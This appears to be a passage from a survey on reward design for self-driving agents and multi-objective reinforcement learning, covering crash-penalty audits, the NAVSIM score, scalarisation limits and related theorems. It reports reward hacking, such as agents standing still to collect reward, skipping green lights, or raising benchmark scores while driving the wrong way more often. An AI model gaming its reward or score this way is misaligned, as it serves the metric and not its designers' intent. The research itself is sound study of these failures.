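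CIRL deducts 100 points for hitting a pedestrian or a vehicle. At 60 km/h the car earns 60 points every tenth of a second, so the penalty equals the reward for less than 0.2 seconds of driving. CIRL also deducts 100 points for every tenth of a second in the oncoming lane, so a full second there loses ten times as many points as hitting a pedestrian.

Seven of the 10 rewards, including CIRL, are unweighted sums. The constants inside the terms act as weights, and so does the choice of applying a penalty once or at every step.

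Knox and colleagues had to make assumptions to get these figures, such as a one-kilometre route when a paper didn't give enough information about its length. They also ignored discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Discounting probably wouldn't have helped the seven rewards that failed, because it shrinks a penalty at the end of a trip more than the progress earned before it. They say the racing game shouldn't be judged by the standards of real roads.

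### How much crashing a reward accepts

The third check asks how often a car could crash before the reward favoured leaving it parked. Suppose a policy completes a share p of its trips and crashes halfway on the rest. Its average return equals that of the parked car when

G(idle) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

where G is the return for each kind of trip. Solving for p gives

p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

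Knox and colleagues call this the indifference point. To convert it to a distance, note that the car completes p / (1 − p) trips for every crash and also covers half a trip before crashing. So

kilometres per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

In the intersection task, the car gets 1 point for crossing, loses 10 for a collision and loses 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds that pass. Knox and colleagues assumed that a crossing takes four seconds and covers about 20 metres, and that a car that never moves runs out of time after 20 seconds. The three returns are then:

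- success: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8
- crash halfway: −10 − 0.1 = −10.1
- parked: −1

The indifference point is therefore 9.1 / 10.9, or about 0.835. Driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one crossing in six, or one collision every 0.11 kilometres. The limit for LeTS-Drive is one collision every 1.02 kilometres, the strictest of the nine. The seven rewards that failed the earlier check have no such limit, because even driving that is certain to end in a crash scores higher than staying parked.

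Knox and colleagues compared the nine rewards with their estimate of how far a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American drives per crash. None of the rewards required safer driving than that. LeTS-Drive's reward would accept a car that crashed 2,000 times as often, which implies that their estimate was roughly 2,000 kilometres per crash.

Knox and colleagues calculated the estimate by multiplying the crash rate of 16- and 17-year-old drivers by 37. The crash rate comes from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research organisation, which published rates of police-reported crashes by age for 2014–2015. Drivers aged 16 and 17 had the most crashes per kilometre. The factor of 37 comes from a 2007 study, which estimated that crash risk at a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or above is 37 times the normal level.

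The result is rough because the 37-fold increase may not hold for teenagers and police reports miss many minor collisions. Average crash rates also include long stretches of easy road, while the intersection task covers only the dangerous part of a trip. But even large errors would be small compared with a factor of 2,000.

With the other numbers unchanged, the intersection reward's distance per crash, in kilometres, is the collision penalty divided by 90. To reach 2,000 kilometres per crash, the penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000.

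A reward can fail both checks and still produce a careful driver. All nine rewards give a successful trip a higher return than a crash, so an agent that can avoid a collision without giving anything up has a reason to do so. The danger arises when the agent has to give up progress to avoid a collision, as the cautious car did.

### Weights set by trial and error

Eight of the author teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written a linear reward and tuned it by trial and error.

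This method probably explains why the audit found no spectacular loopholes, since designers would have noticed them and changed the reward. But it favors weights that help a particular agent learn, which may differ from weights that reflect how bad a crash is. Knox and colleagues observe that these papers made learning easier partly by using low collision penalties.

They also warn that the weights may suit only the conditions in which the designer tested them. They suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the trial agents, so it may find behaviour that did not appear in the trials. The reward also favours the algorithm that the designer used while tuning it, which biases comparisons between training algorithms.

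Knox and colleagues accept two kinds of adjustment. A designer may tune temporary hints that help the agent learn, as long as they stay separate from the true reward. A designer may also change the true reward after watching an agent and realising that the reward measures the wrong thing.

### The objection to heavy penalties

With a heavy crash penalty, a driving agent can learn not to move. The agent drives badly at the start of training, so it may correctly learn that driving is too dangerous and stop practising.

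The intersection task shows how this could happen. With a collision penalty of X, driving beats staying parked only when the chance of a crash is below

1.8 / (X + 0.9)

Driving scores better than staying put only if the agent crashes on fewer than about 16.5% of crossings when the crash penalty is 10, 1.8% when it is 100 and 0.18% when it is 1,000. An agent that crashes on 10% of its crossings therefore does better by driving when the penalty is 10 and by staying put when it is 100. With the penalty of 180,000, driving is worthwhile only if the agent crashes on fewer than one crossing in 100,000.

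Knox and colleagues reply that training could begin with a policy that already drives fairly well, or with a small penalty that the designer raises to its true value as the agent improves. In the intersection task, the penalty might rise from 10 to 100 once the agent crashed on fewer than 1.8% of its crossings. The agent would keep practising, and the final reward would still reflect how bad a crash is.

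This answers the objection in principle, but Knox and colleagues left it to later research to show that it works. The last stages could be hard because an agent that rarely crashes gives the optimiser few crashes to learn from.

### Rewards since the audit

The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues cites 13 papers that simply add the terms, nine that use hand-tuned weights, and five that switch between rewards depending on the situation. Several of these papers also appear in the 2021 audit, so the two surveys are not independent.

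In a plain sum, the size of each term acts as a hidden weight, although the review objects that such a sum gives safety the same weight as progress. The review lists both LeTS-Drive and CIRL as plain sums. In LeTS-Drive, the penalty for a collision at average speed is about 74 times the combined time and acceleration penalties of a successful trip. In CIRL, the collision penalty is 1/360 of the reward for driving one kilometre.

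Abouelazm and colleagues also found nine papers that left comfort out of the reward, and two that penalised hard braking, which could discourage an emergency stop. No paper adjusted its reward to driving conditions such as bad weather. Apart from Knox and colleagues' checks, they found no framework for testing a driving reward. They consider driving too complex for those checks to be practical by hand, and suggest building an automatic test that starts from software for generating dangerous traffic situations.

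### Penalising risk before a crash

A penalty that applies only after a collision does not distinguish a near miss from a safe drive. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty for risk at every step. Its reward also ranks the driving objectives, and the weight falls by a factor of four at each level. Progress has a weight of 1, driving style 0.25 and comfort 0.0625. Risk is on the same level as progress.

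A collision ends the trip and subtracts between 25 and 50 points, depending on the car's speed. At the target speed of 4 metres per second, the penalty is about 42 points, and the car gains about 0.67 points per step for progress. A collision therefore cancels about 62 steps of progress, compared with fewer than two in CIRL. Running out of time carries no penalty, so the car has less incentive to force its way through when it should wait.

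The risk penalty grows as the car gets too close to something. One part uses a fixed safe distance, and the other a distance that depends on speed. When the car follows another vehicle, the second distance assumes that the leader brakes as hard as possible while the car behind accelerates for a moment and then brakes gently:

safe distance = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2c

Here v is the car's speed, u is the leader's speed, ρ is the reaction time, a is the car's maximum acceleration, b is its gentle braking and c is the leader's hardest braking. With the published settings (ρ = 0.3, a = 6, b = 4 and c = 8) and both vehicles moving at 4 metres per second, the safe distance is about 4.7 metres.

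The researchers trained three agents to cross simulated intersections without traffic lights. The table compares the two that differed only in the risk penalty. Traffic is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum.

| Traffic | Risk penalty | Success | Collision | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No | 64.0% | 35.5% | 0.2% |
| | Yes | 73.1% | 19.6% | 7.3% |
| 75% | No | 45.5% | 53.9% | 0.1% |
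| | Yes | 60.6% | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| 100% | No | 36.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% |
| | Yes | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% |

On average, collisions fell from 50.7% of trips to 29.6%. The paper reports this as a 21% decrease, but it is a decrease of 21 percentage points, or about 42%. The car also left the road more often, perhaps while keeping its distance from other vehicles. This offset almost half of the gain, so collisions and road departures together fell from 50.8% of trips to 39.3%. The new penalty helped, but the car still crashed on roughly a fifth or more of its trips, even in light traffic.

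### A single reward for finishing the route

Another approach is to drop most of the terms. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, reward a car almost entirely for the share of the route it completes. At each step, the reward is

r = route completed × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

The whole route is worth 100 points. Each p is 1 if the car obeys a particular rule, such as the speed limit, and lower if it doesn't. A major violation such as a collision ends the trip, so the car earns nothing for the rest of the route. T is an extra penalty of 1 point for colliding or running a red light.

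Jaeger and colleagues compared this reward with that of Roach, an earlier driving agent whose reward adds terms for speed, position and direction. Agents trained with Roach's reward receive reward for standing still at a red light, so some learned to wait through the green light for the next red one.

The comparison also depended on how much driving the optimiser used for each update. With 256 samples, Roach's reward led to a driving score of 34 out of 100 and CaRL's to 21. With 1,024 samples, Roach's reward led to a score of 2 and CaRL's to 38, because the agent trained on Roach's reward got stuck standing still on many routes, where it could score well on position and direction without moving.

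The final CaRL agent scored 64, compared with 22 for Roach. Its collision rate with pedestrians was 0.01, against 0.45 for Roach, and its rate with vehicles was 0.36, against 2.42. The reward alone doesn't explain this improvement, since CaRL trained on 300 million samples, about 30 times as many as earlier work. When each reward had its better setting and the same amount of data, CaRL led by only four points. Its main advantage was that it kept working as training grew. A rule-based driver with extra information about upcoming hazards scored higher, at 73.

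CaRL's reward would fail Knox and colleagues' parked-car test because a car that completes half the route and then crashes gets 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car gets 0. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately keep the extra penalty for crashing small so that the agent isn't punished for starting to drive. On 1.5-kilometre routes, the penalty would have to be about 133,000 points for driving to outscore parking only when the car averages more than 2,000 kilometres per crash.

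A crash also loses the car fewer points the later it happens on the route. Compared with finishing safely, a crash loses 51 points at the halfway mark but only 2 points when the car has completed 99% of the route. The reward therefore protects pedestrians near the destination less than those near the start, although the harm to them is the same.

In 2021, Knox and colleagues pointed out another weakness of route completion. A taxi that always stops halfway earns the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the others. The researchers would prefer the second taxi for their own commutes.

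### The NAVSIM score

Researchers also train driving agents on benchmark scores. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a widely used benchmark in which an agent sees a recorded traffic scene and plans a path for the next four seconds. A simulator moves the car along the path while the other vehicles repeat what they did in the recording. The score, which *NAVSIM* calls the PDM Score, is

no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

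Every term runs from 0 to 1. The collision term is 0 if the car is at fault for hitting a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, and 0.5 if it hits a static object. The drivable-area term is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. The time-to-collision term is 0 if the car would soon collide at its current speed and direction. The comfort term depends on whether acceleration and jerk stay within limits.

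Within a scene, no amount of progress can make up for hitting a pedestrian, because the first two terms multiply the rest. A stationary car that breaks no rules scores 7/12 (about 0.58), while a car that hits another road user scores 0, so the scoring rule passes the parked-car test.

It does much worse on the indifference-point test, because the benchmark averages the scores over thousands of scenes. An otherwise perfect car scores higher than the stationary one if it crashes in fewer than 5/12 of its scenes. At 36 km/h, each scene covers 40 metres, so the indifference point is one collision every 76 metres, which is even more lenient than the intersection reward's.

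The average also allows less extreme trades of safety for progress. Suppose one policy hits another road user in 1% of scenes but is otherwise perfect, and a second never crashes but makes 5% less progress. The first averages 0.99 and the second about 0.979, so the more dangerous policy scores higher.

*NAVSIM* took the weights of 5, 5 and 2 from an earlier planner and competition. It calls the choice robust because the top three entries in its 2024 competition kept their places when the weights were equal. But changing the weights could still alter what an agent trained on the score learns.

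### Training on the score

The PDM Score gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, tested the effect with 42 pairs of paths. In each pair, they shifted one path sideways into an oncoming lane and kept everything that affects the score nearly the same. The wrong-way paths covered an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic, yet the average scores differed by only 0.00002.

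They then compared published agents before and after reinforcement learning:

| Agent | Score before | Score after | Correct direction before | Correct direction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.980 | 0.967 |
| ReCogDrive, larger | 0.869 | 0.903 | 0.980 | 0.974 |
| NoRD | 0.738 | 0.846 | 0.946 | 0.963 |

Both ReCogDrive agents and NoRD trained on the PDM Score. The ReCogDrive agents got better scores but drove in the wrong direction more often. NoRD improved on both measures, perhaps because it started lower and had more general mistakes to correct.

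The comfort term is in the score, but only 0.14% of the paths that Zhu and colleagues tested failed it, so it rarely distinguishes between paths. In a related benchmark with a similar comfort term, reinforcement learning raised Plan-R1's overall score but also increased its strongest jerks.

Some of the gains from reinforcement learning disappeared when Zhu and colleagues changed how the simulator moved the car. They tested an agent called Qwen-Drive on 288 difficult scenes, letting it replan every half-second. When a controller steered the simulated car along the planned path, reinforcement learning reduced road departures from 66 to 27, but it increased them from 26 to 111 when the simulator placed the car exactly at each planned position. The controller may have smoothed out faults in the agent's plans, although Zhu and colleagues did not establish the cause.

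### The second version

NAVSIM's first version gives driving direction no weight, but the second corrects this by making it a multiplier on the whole score (*Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, 2026). In the full formula, given in *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the terms for collisions, staying on the road, driving direction and traffic lights multiply the rest. Progress and time to collision keep their weights of 5, while lane-keeping and two measures of comfort each have a weight of 2.

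With the new terms, a stationary car that passes everything except progress would score 11/16, or about 0.69, compared with 0.58 in the first version.

The second version also ignores a violation if the human driver in the recording broke the same rule, according to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026). This makes sense if the driver had to cross a line to get around a parked lorry, but it also excuses an agent for repeating a human mistake.

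The broader score shows trade-offs that the first version did not. In the second version's official test, the smaller ReCogDrive agent stayed on the road more often and made more progress after reinforcement learning. However, one comfort score fell from 0.76 to 0.33 on the original scenes, and the agent's overall score did not clearly change (0.278 before and 0.270 after).

### Scores for simulated traffic

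A score can put a high weight on collisions without rewarding safe driving. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition to simulate the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in a traffic scene. In 2023, the competition's overall score gave double weight to the terms for collisions and road departures.

That score measures realism, meaning how closely the simulated behaviour matches what Waymo recorded on real roads. Montali and colleagues point out that simulated traffic could avoid every collision by standing still, so a collision rate of zero isn't necessarily realistic. The double weight therefore rewards a realistic pattern of collisions and road departures, and doesn't indicate how heavily to penalise a crash when training a car to drive.

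## Trade-offs that no set of weights can select

Better weights would repair many of the driving rewards in the last section. But a weighted sum can also pass over a reasonable compromise whatever the weights are. Suppose a car could follow three policies, with these invented scores:

| Policy | Safety | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Parked | 1 | 0 |
| Reckless | 0 | 1 |
| Compromise | 0.4 | 0.4 |

All three are Pareto optimal, since switching from one to another always improves one metric and worsens the other. If the weight on safety is w and the weight on progress is 1 − w, the weighted sums are:

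- parked: w
- reckless: 1 − w
- compromise: 0.4w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4

Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so one of the extreme policies always scores higher than the compromise. A designer who raised the safety weight gradually from 0 to 1 would get the reckless policy until the weight reached 0.5 and the parked one after that.

### Why a straight line misses the compromise

On a graph with safety on the horizontal axis and progress on the vertical axis, each policy is a point. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. The weights set the line's slope, and lines further up and to the right have higher sums. Maximising the sum means moving the line up and to the right, without changing its slope, as far as it can go while still touching an achievable point.

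A string pulled tight around the outer side of the points, from parked to reckless, would touch every point that the ruler can touch last. Here the string runs straight through (0.5, 0.5), and the compromise lies behind it. Changing the weights only tilts the ruler, so no set of weights can select the compromise. With three metrics, the ruler becomes a flat sheet and the same argument applies.

The convex hull of the points is the shape inside a string pulled tight around all of them. The Pareto optimal trade-offs form the Pareto front, and a concave region is a dent in that front. If the compromise scored 0.55 on both metrics, it would push the string outwards, and any safety weight between 0.45 and 0.55 would select it.

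Positive weights always lead to a Pareto optimal policy, but some Pareto optimal policies cannot be reached with any set of weights.

Even when suitable weights exist, they can be hard to find. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that an agent's results can change very unevenly as the weights change. In their work on avoiding side effects, getting a safe policy on some problems took much more tuning with a single reward than with separate rewards.

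### Tossing a coin

A good defense of the weighted sum is that the car could choose between the parked and reckless policies at random before each trip, with equal probability. Its average scores would be (0.5, 0.5), which beats the compromise on both metrics. If random choices are allowed, the compromise isn't Pareto optimal, and on average the designer loses nothing when the weighted sum fails to select it.

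*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies tasks with a fixed length and a finite number of situations and actions. It proves that the average scores of all policies, including random ones, form a flat-sided shape with no dents. Every Pareto optimal policy therefore maximises the weighted sum for some set of positive weights. This guarantee fails if policies must be deterministic, meaning that they always take the same action in the same situation.

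A mixture of a few policies is also enough for many rules other than the weighted sum. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves this for any rule under which improving one average score, with the others unchanged, always gives a better result. The best policy under such a rule is a mixture of at most K deterministic Pareto optimal policies, where K is the number of metrics. With two metrics, such as safety and progress, that means choosing at random between at most two policies, possibly with unequal probabilities.

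But the weighted sum can't determine the bias. With equal weights, the parked policy, the reckless policy and every mixture of the two all score 0.5, so training could produce any of them. With any other weights, either the parked policy or the reckless policy scores strictly highest. Qiu and colleagues make the same point with two actions that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2).

They prefer the Chebyshev rule, which minimises the largest weighted gap between an objective and its ideal value. In the driving example, if safety and progress both have an ideal value of 1, and the weights are 0.75 on safety and 0.25 on progress, the car would park on 75% of its trips. Changing the weights would change that percentage smoothly.

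### When every trip matters

The coin toss scores (0.5, 0.5) only as an average over trips, because the car stays parked on half of them and is entirely unsafe on the other half.

Whether the coin toss is worse than the compromise depends on what the safety score measures. If it is the chance of completing a trip without a crash, the car crashes on 60% of trips under the compromise and 50% under the coin toss, so the reply holds. Suppose instead that the score measures the gap the car leaves when passing cyclists, and that 0.4 is tight but enough to avoid hitting anyone. The car then never hits a cyclist under the compromise. Under the coin toss, it leaves no gap on half of its trips and hits cyclists, despite leaving a generous gap on the other half.

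The two cases call for different calculations. Let G be the list of returns from one trip, with one return for each metric, and let u be a utility function, a rule that turns such a list into a number for how good the result is. A designer can then maximise either of these:

utility of average returns = u(average of G)

average utility of returns = average of u(G)

Hayes and colleagues call the first "scalarised expected returns", which suits someone who cares only about long-run totals, such as a taxi company paying for energy. They call the second "expected scalarised returns", which suits someone who has to live with the result of a single trip.

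Suppose u is the lower of the two scores, and the compromise scores (0.4, 0.4) on every trip:

| Policy | Utility of average returns | Average utility of returns |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0 |
| Compromise | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The coin toss scores higher on the first measure, and the compromise scores higher on the second. If u is a weighted sum, the two measures are equal for each option, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. The coin toss then scores 0.5 and the compromise 0.4, whatever the weights. A weighted sum of these scores therefore can't represent a preference for making every trip acceptable.

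*Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that existing algorithms ignore preferences about how returns are distributed, and that these preferences are particularly important in settings such as autonomous driving. The paper extends Pareto optimality to compare whole distributions of returns instead of averages.

### The dispute over a single reward

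The three-policy example counts against weighted sums. The dispute between Silver's and Vamplew's teams is about whether any single reward is enough.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) supports its case with the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go with a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. It learned to balance attack against defence and to play safe when ahead, although it was directly rewarded for neither. Earlier researchers had given such abilities separate objectives and found them very hard to combine. An agent can therefore learn to weigh many considerations that its designer never listed.

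Silver and colleagues also regard learning with several objectives as a special case of maximising reward. They argue that a method built for it usually won't generalise, whereas a solution to the general problem would also cover the special cases.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with one entry. A method that handles lists of any length can also handle a single reward, but not vice versa.

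Vamplew and colleagues' best argument is about safety. Even if a single reward is enough to produce intelligence, maximising it can still be dangerous. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a point for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn about tides, persuade people to help, and found a pebble-collecting company. They use this example to show how much intelligence a simple reward can produce. Vamplew and colleagues compare it to a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources.

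Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate rewards help when priorities are unclear or change. They describe an automated factory where a parrot gets loose. An agent that tracks its objectives separately could detect that it has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production, and shut down or ask a person. An agent that has learned only a combined reward can't easily adapt if people later change their priorities, because it has to learn from a new reward. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley concede that methods with separate rewards generally need more computation, especially when there are many objectives.

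The two sides are partly answering different questions. AlphaZero's designers cared about attack and defence only as means of winning, whereas a car's designers want cyclists to be safe whether or not that helps the car reach its destination. Silver and colleagues' hypothesis is about which abilities reward can produce, and they distinguish it from the older reward hypothesis, which holds that rewards can represent all goals. But Sutton, one of Silver's co-authors, seems to accept the older, stronger hypothesis too. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall him telling them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

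### One number without a weighted sum

A single reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. If the car received the lower of its two scores at the end of each trip, the compromise would earn 0.4 and the other two policies 0, so this reward would select the compromise, which no set of weights can do.

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley consider a rule that maximises one objective as long as another reaches a threshold. Training an agent on this rule is difficult because the agent might pass the threshold early in a task and fall below it later, so nobody can calculate the true reward until the end. Something outside the agent has to keep a running total for each objective, and the agent receives a reward only at the last step. A car trained this way would drive for 20 minutes and then receive one number, with no indication of which turn or lane change had raised or lowered it.

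Their alternative is to give the agent the separate rewards at each step, along with the utility function. The agent still reduces everything to one number when it chooses an action, but it does so internally and keeps the separate values. The dispute here is therefore more about when to calculate that number than about whether one number can rank the options.

Some goals, however, can't be captured by any reward. Suppose the designer wants to maximise the lower of the two *average* scores. The parked and reckless policies are each worth 0 on this measure, and a coin toss between them is worth 0.5. But a reward averaged over trips always gives the coin toss a value halfway between those of the two policies. It can't rank the coin toss above both, even if the reward depends on everything that happened on each trip.

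### What Skalse and Abate prove

Most reinforcement learning uses a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) determines exactly which goals with several metrics such a reward can express.

Suppose a fixed task has several metrics, each of which is itself a Markovian reward. A goal is a ranking of all policies, including randomized ones, that depends only on each policy's average discounted return on each metric. A theorem states that if any single Markovian reward produces that ranking, then some weighted sum of the metrics produces it too. So if no weighted sum can express a goal, no other Markovian reward can express it either.

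A Markovian reward assigns a fixed amount to each action in each situation. A policy's average return is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by how often the policy takes that action in that situation, with later occasions discounted. Each metric is calculated in the same way. If a ranking of policies depends only on the metrics, two policies that tie on every metric must also tie on any Markovian reward that reproduces the ranking. Only a weighted sum of the metrics has this property.

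Skalse and Abate then identify four goals that no Markovian reward can express, apart from trivial cases:

- maximise the lowest average score
- reach the minimum standard on as many metrics as possible
- bring one metric up to a minimum standard, then maximise another
- follow a strict order of priority

In one of the trivial cases, the same metric is lowest for every policy, so maximising the lowest score means maximising that metric. The third goal is probably closest to what car designers want, with safety as the metric that must meet a standard.

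These results concern the demanding task of ranking every policy correctly. Skalse and Abate also show that a Markovian reward can make any single deterministic policy the best one if that policy chooses actions from the current situation alone. The designer gives 0 for each action the policy would take and −1 for any other. This would work for the compromise only if the designer already knew what it would do in every situation, which would leave little to learn.

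The test covers the whole ranking of policies because training on a complex task rarely finds the best one, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. That is a fair reason, but a reward also fails the test if its only mistake is to misrank two very bad policies. A goal can therefore be inexpressible in this sense and still have a reward that leads to good behaviour.

Looser definitions of a task don't remove the problem entirely. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent might take. For each definition, they found at least one task that no Markovian reward can express. Skalse and Abate give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. A Markovian reward can't make this the only best policy, because the player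 could do just as well by always choosing rock.

### Caution about risk

Skalse and Abate's second theorem concerns the average utility of returns. Suppose one policy always earns 5, and another earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The second has a higher average return, 5.5, but a cautious person might prefer the first. Economists often represent such caution with a utility function that flattens out as returns rise, such as a square root. With a square root, the first policy has an average utility of about 2.24 and the second about 1.66.

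Skalse and Abate prove that a designer cannot build this caution into a new Markovian reward whose return is the square root of the old one if the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is in practice. Under this condition, any new reward that ranks every conceivable path as the old one did has a return equal to the old return multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. This rules out the square root and the other standard formulas for caution.

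The reason is that whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned, and past earnings do not affect a Markovian reward. However, if each situation can be reached in only one way, it reveals the whole history, and the designer could build the cautious reward. This would require detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward might not work in a different one.

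This seems to contradict Silver and colleagues, who list "risk-seeking or risk-averse utilities" among the things a single reward can represent. But the two papers define reward differently. Silver and colleagues allow the reward at each step to depend on everything that has happened so far, while Skalse and Abate don't. The missing history prevents a Markovian reward from expressing this kind of caution, so a single number that included the history could express it.

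### Strict priorities

A strict order of priority is a harder case. It always ranks the safer policy higher and uses progress only to break exact ties in safety. This is called a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

With a short list of policies, a large weight can reproduce the safety-first order. If any two policies that differ in safety differ by at least 0.0001, and progress never varies by more than 1, a safety weight above 10,000 is enough. But when policies can be random, there is no smallest difference in safety. Suppose a slow policy scores (1, 0.5) for safety and progress, and a fast one scores (1, 0.9). Replacing the fast policy with the reckless one on 1 trip in 100,000 lowers safety by 0.00001. This mixture should rank below the slow policy, but with a weight of 10,000 it ranks above it,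 because it loses only 0.1 for safety and gains 0.4 for progress. A higher weight would fix this comparison, but it would fail in the same way if the reckless trips were rare enough.

Skalse and Abate's proof that no Markovian reward can express a strict order builds on the earlier result about hackable rewards. That result implies that a reward that never contradicts the safety metric must either rank policies exactly as the metric does or treat them all as equal, so it can't use progress to break ties in safety.

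An argument from the theory of rational choice covers more than Markovian rewards. In 1947, von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences meet four conditions, one number for each outcome is enough to represent them, and the person acts as if maximising the average of that number. One of the conditions, continuity, requires that if the person prefers a fast trip to a slow trip, and a slow trip to a fatal crash, some gamble between the fast trip and the crash is exactly as good to them as the slow trip.

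*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) examines preferences that put safety first, so that any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than any safe alternative. For example, a fast trip with no chance of a crash is better than a slow, safe trip, but a fast trip with a one-in-a-trillion chance of a crash is worse. No probability of a crash makes the two trips equally good, so continuity fails and no single number can represent the preference.

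Hausner showed in 1954 that, without continuity, a list of numbers compared in order can still represent the preferences. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that two numbers are enough if there is one outcome this bad and preferences among safe outcomes meet all four conditions. The agent first compares the probability of staying safe and then, if that is equal, the expected reward. In their example, an agent gives up a high reward on one side of a map because the other side is safer. Where both directions are equally safe, it goes towards the reward.

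Few people would want this rule for a car, because the car would hardly ever drive. A more realistic rule is to meet a minimum standard of safety and then maximize progress, but by Skalse and Abate's first theorem, a Markovian reward can't express that rule either. Methods that enforce either rule keep the scores separate.

### Scalarisation in two small environments

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested how many trade-offs different methods find in practice. They used two simulated tasks in which the agent has a limited set of situations and actions:

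- In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine looks for treasure and loses a point for every step. More distant treasures are worth more. The version they used has 10 Pareto optimal solutions on a concave front.
- In Four-Room, an agent collects three kinds of shape on its way to a goal. It has three objectives, and nobody knows the true Pareto front.

Shah and Jeewa compared three versions of Q-learning, a method in which the agent keeps a table of estimated future rewards for each action in each situation. One version chose actions by weighted sum and another by the Chebyshev rule. They trained both repeatedly, varying the weights in steps of 0.1, which gave 11 combinations for Deep Sea Treasure and, by their count, 64 for Four-Room. The third version, Pareto Q-learning, uses no weights and learns many solutions in a single run. They averaged the results over 10 trials.

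The results for Deep Sea Treasure were:

| Method | Solutions found | Area covered |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev rule | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| True Pareto front | 10 | 801.84 |

The weighted sum found only the two extremes, as the geometry predicts. With later rewards and penalties discounted, the nearest treasure was worth 1 with a penalty of 1, and the most distant was worth 18.61 with a penalty of 8.64. The weighted sum missed every solution in between but still scored 97% of the maximum for area covered, so this standard measure of the quality of a set of solutions hardly reveals the problem.

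The coin-toss reply also has force in this example. One of the in-between solutions reaches a treasure worth 6.78 at a cost of 7.46. A submarine that went to the most distant treasure on about 33% of its trips and the nearest on the rest would also average 6.78, at a cost of only about 3.5. Someone who cared only about averages would therefore lose nothing by missing the in-between treasure, but someone who needed a treasure worth at least 6 on every trip would get one on only about a third of them.

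The Chebyshev rule did much worse than Qiu and colleagues' theory might suggest. They showed that the rule can select every Pareto optimal solution when it is applied to complete policies, but Shah and Jeewa's agent applied it to each action separately, using estimates that were still changing. Shah and Jeewa note that this method isn't guaranteed to reach a Pareto optimal solution. Eleven combinations of weights may also have been too few to find 10 solutions.

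In Four-Room, the weighted sum did better than the Chebyshev rule, covering a volume of 71.38 against 49 and finding more solutions (12 against 9 in the paper's table, but 14 against 11 in its text). The weighted sum favoured solutions that collected many red circles, while the Chebyshev rule favoured a balance between green triangles and blue squares. Both methods lost some good solutions they had found earlier in training. Shah and Jeewa couldn't test Pareto Q-learning on this task because its tables would have been too large.

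### Larger models

The study provides little direct evidence about large models. A method whose tables are too big for four simulated rooms can't train a language model. Deep Sea Treasure was designed to have a concave front, so results on it confirm that the problem exists but don't show how common it is.

The geometric limit doesn't depend on the size of the model. Designers of language models could face it whenever a good compromise lies in a dent and each answer matters separately. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the coin-toss argument can be made for them too. But suppose a model gave half its users accurate answers they couldn't understand, and the other half clear answers that were false. It might score well on average for both accuracy and clarity, but nobody would get a useful answer.

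In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew and colleagues report that most multi-objective algorithms are efficient only with a few objectives, and that most research uses two to four. For very large models, learning a full set of Pareto optimal policies may be impractical. One alternative they describe is to train a separate copy of the model for each objective, then blend the copies' parameters to get the desired trade-off.

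A bad result from a weighted sum doesn't prove that no set of weights could select the compromise. When Li and colleagues' model collapsed into nine-token guesses with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, training had failed to find policies with a higher weighted sum. In the three-policy example, however, even a perfect optimiser would not choose the compromise, whatever the weights.

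## How weights are chosen and checked

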